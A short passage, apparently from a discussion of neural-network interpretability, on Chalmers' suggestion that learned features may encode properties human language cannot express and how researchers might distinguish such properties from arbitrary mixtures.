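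Chalmers suggests that researchers may need new notation for contents that human language can't express. They might also learn an unfamiliar property from examples, as people learn a new colour word. However, the examples would again fit more than one property. Without a short description, researchers would find it hard to tell an unfamiliar property from an arbitrary mixture. They can check whether the feature keeps improving the network's predictions on data from new sources. If it does, it is probably more than an accident of the training data, but it could still be a mixture of several useful properties.
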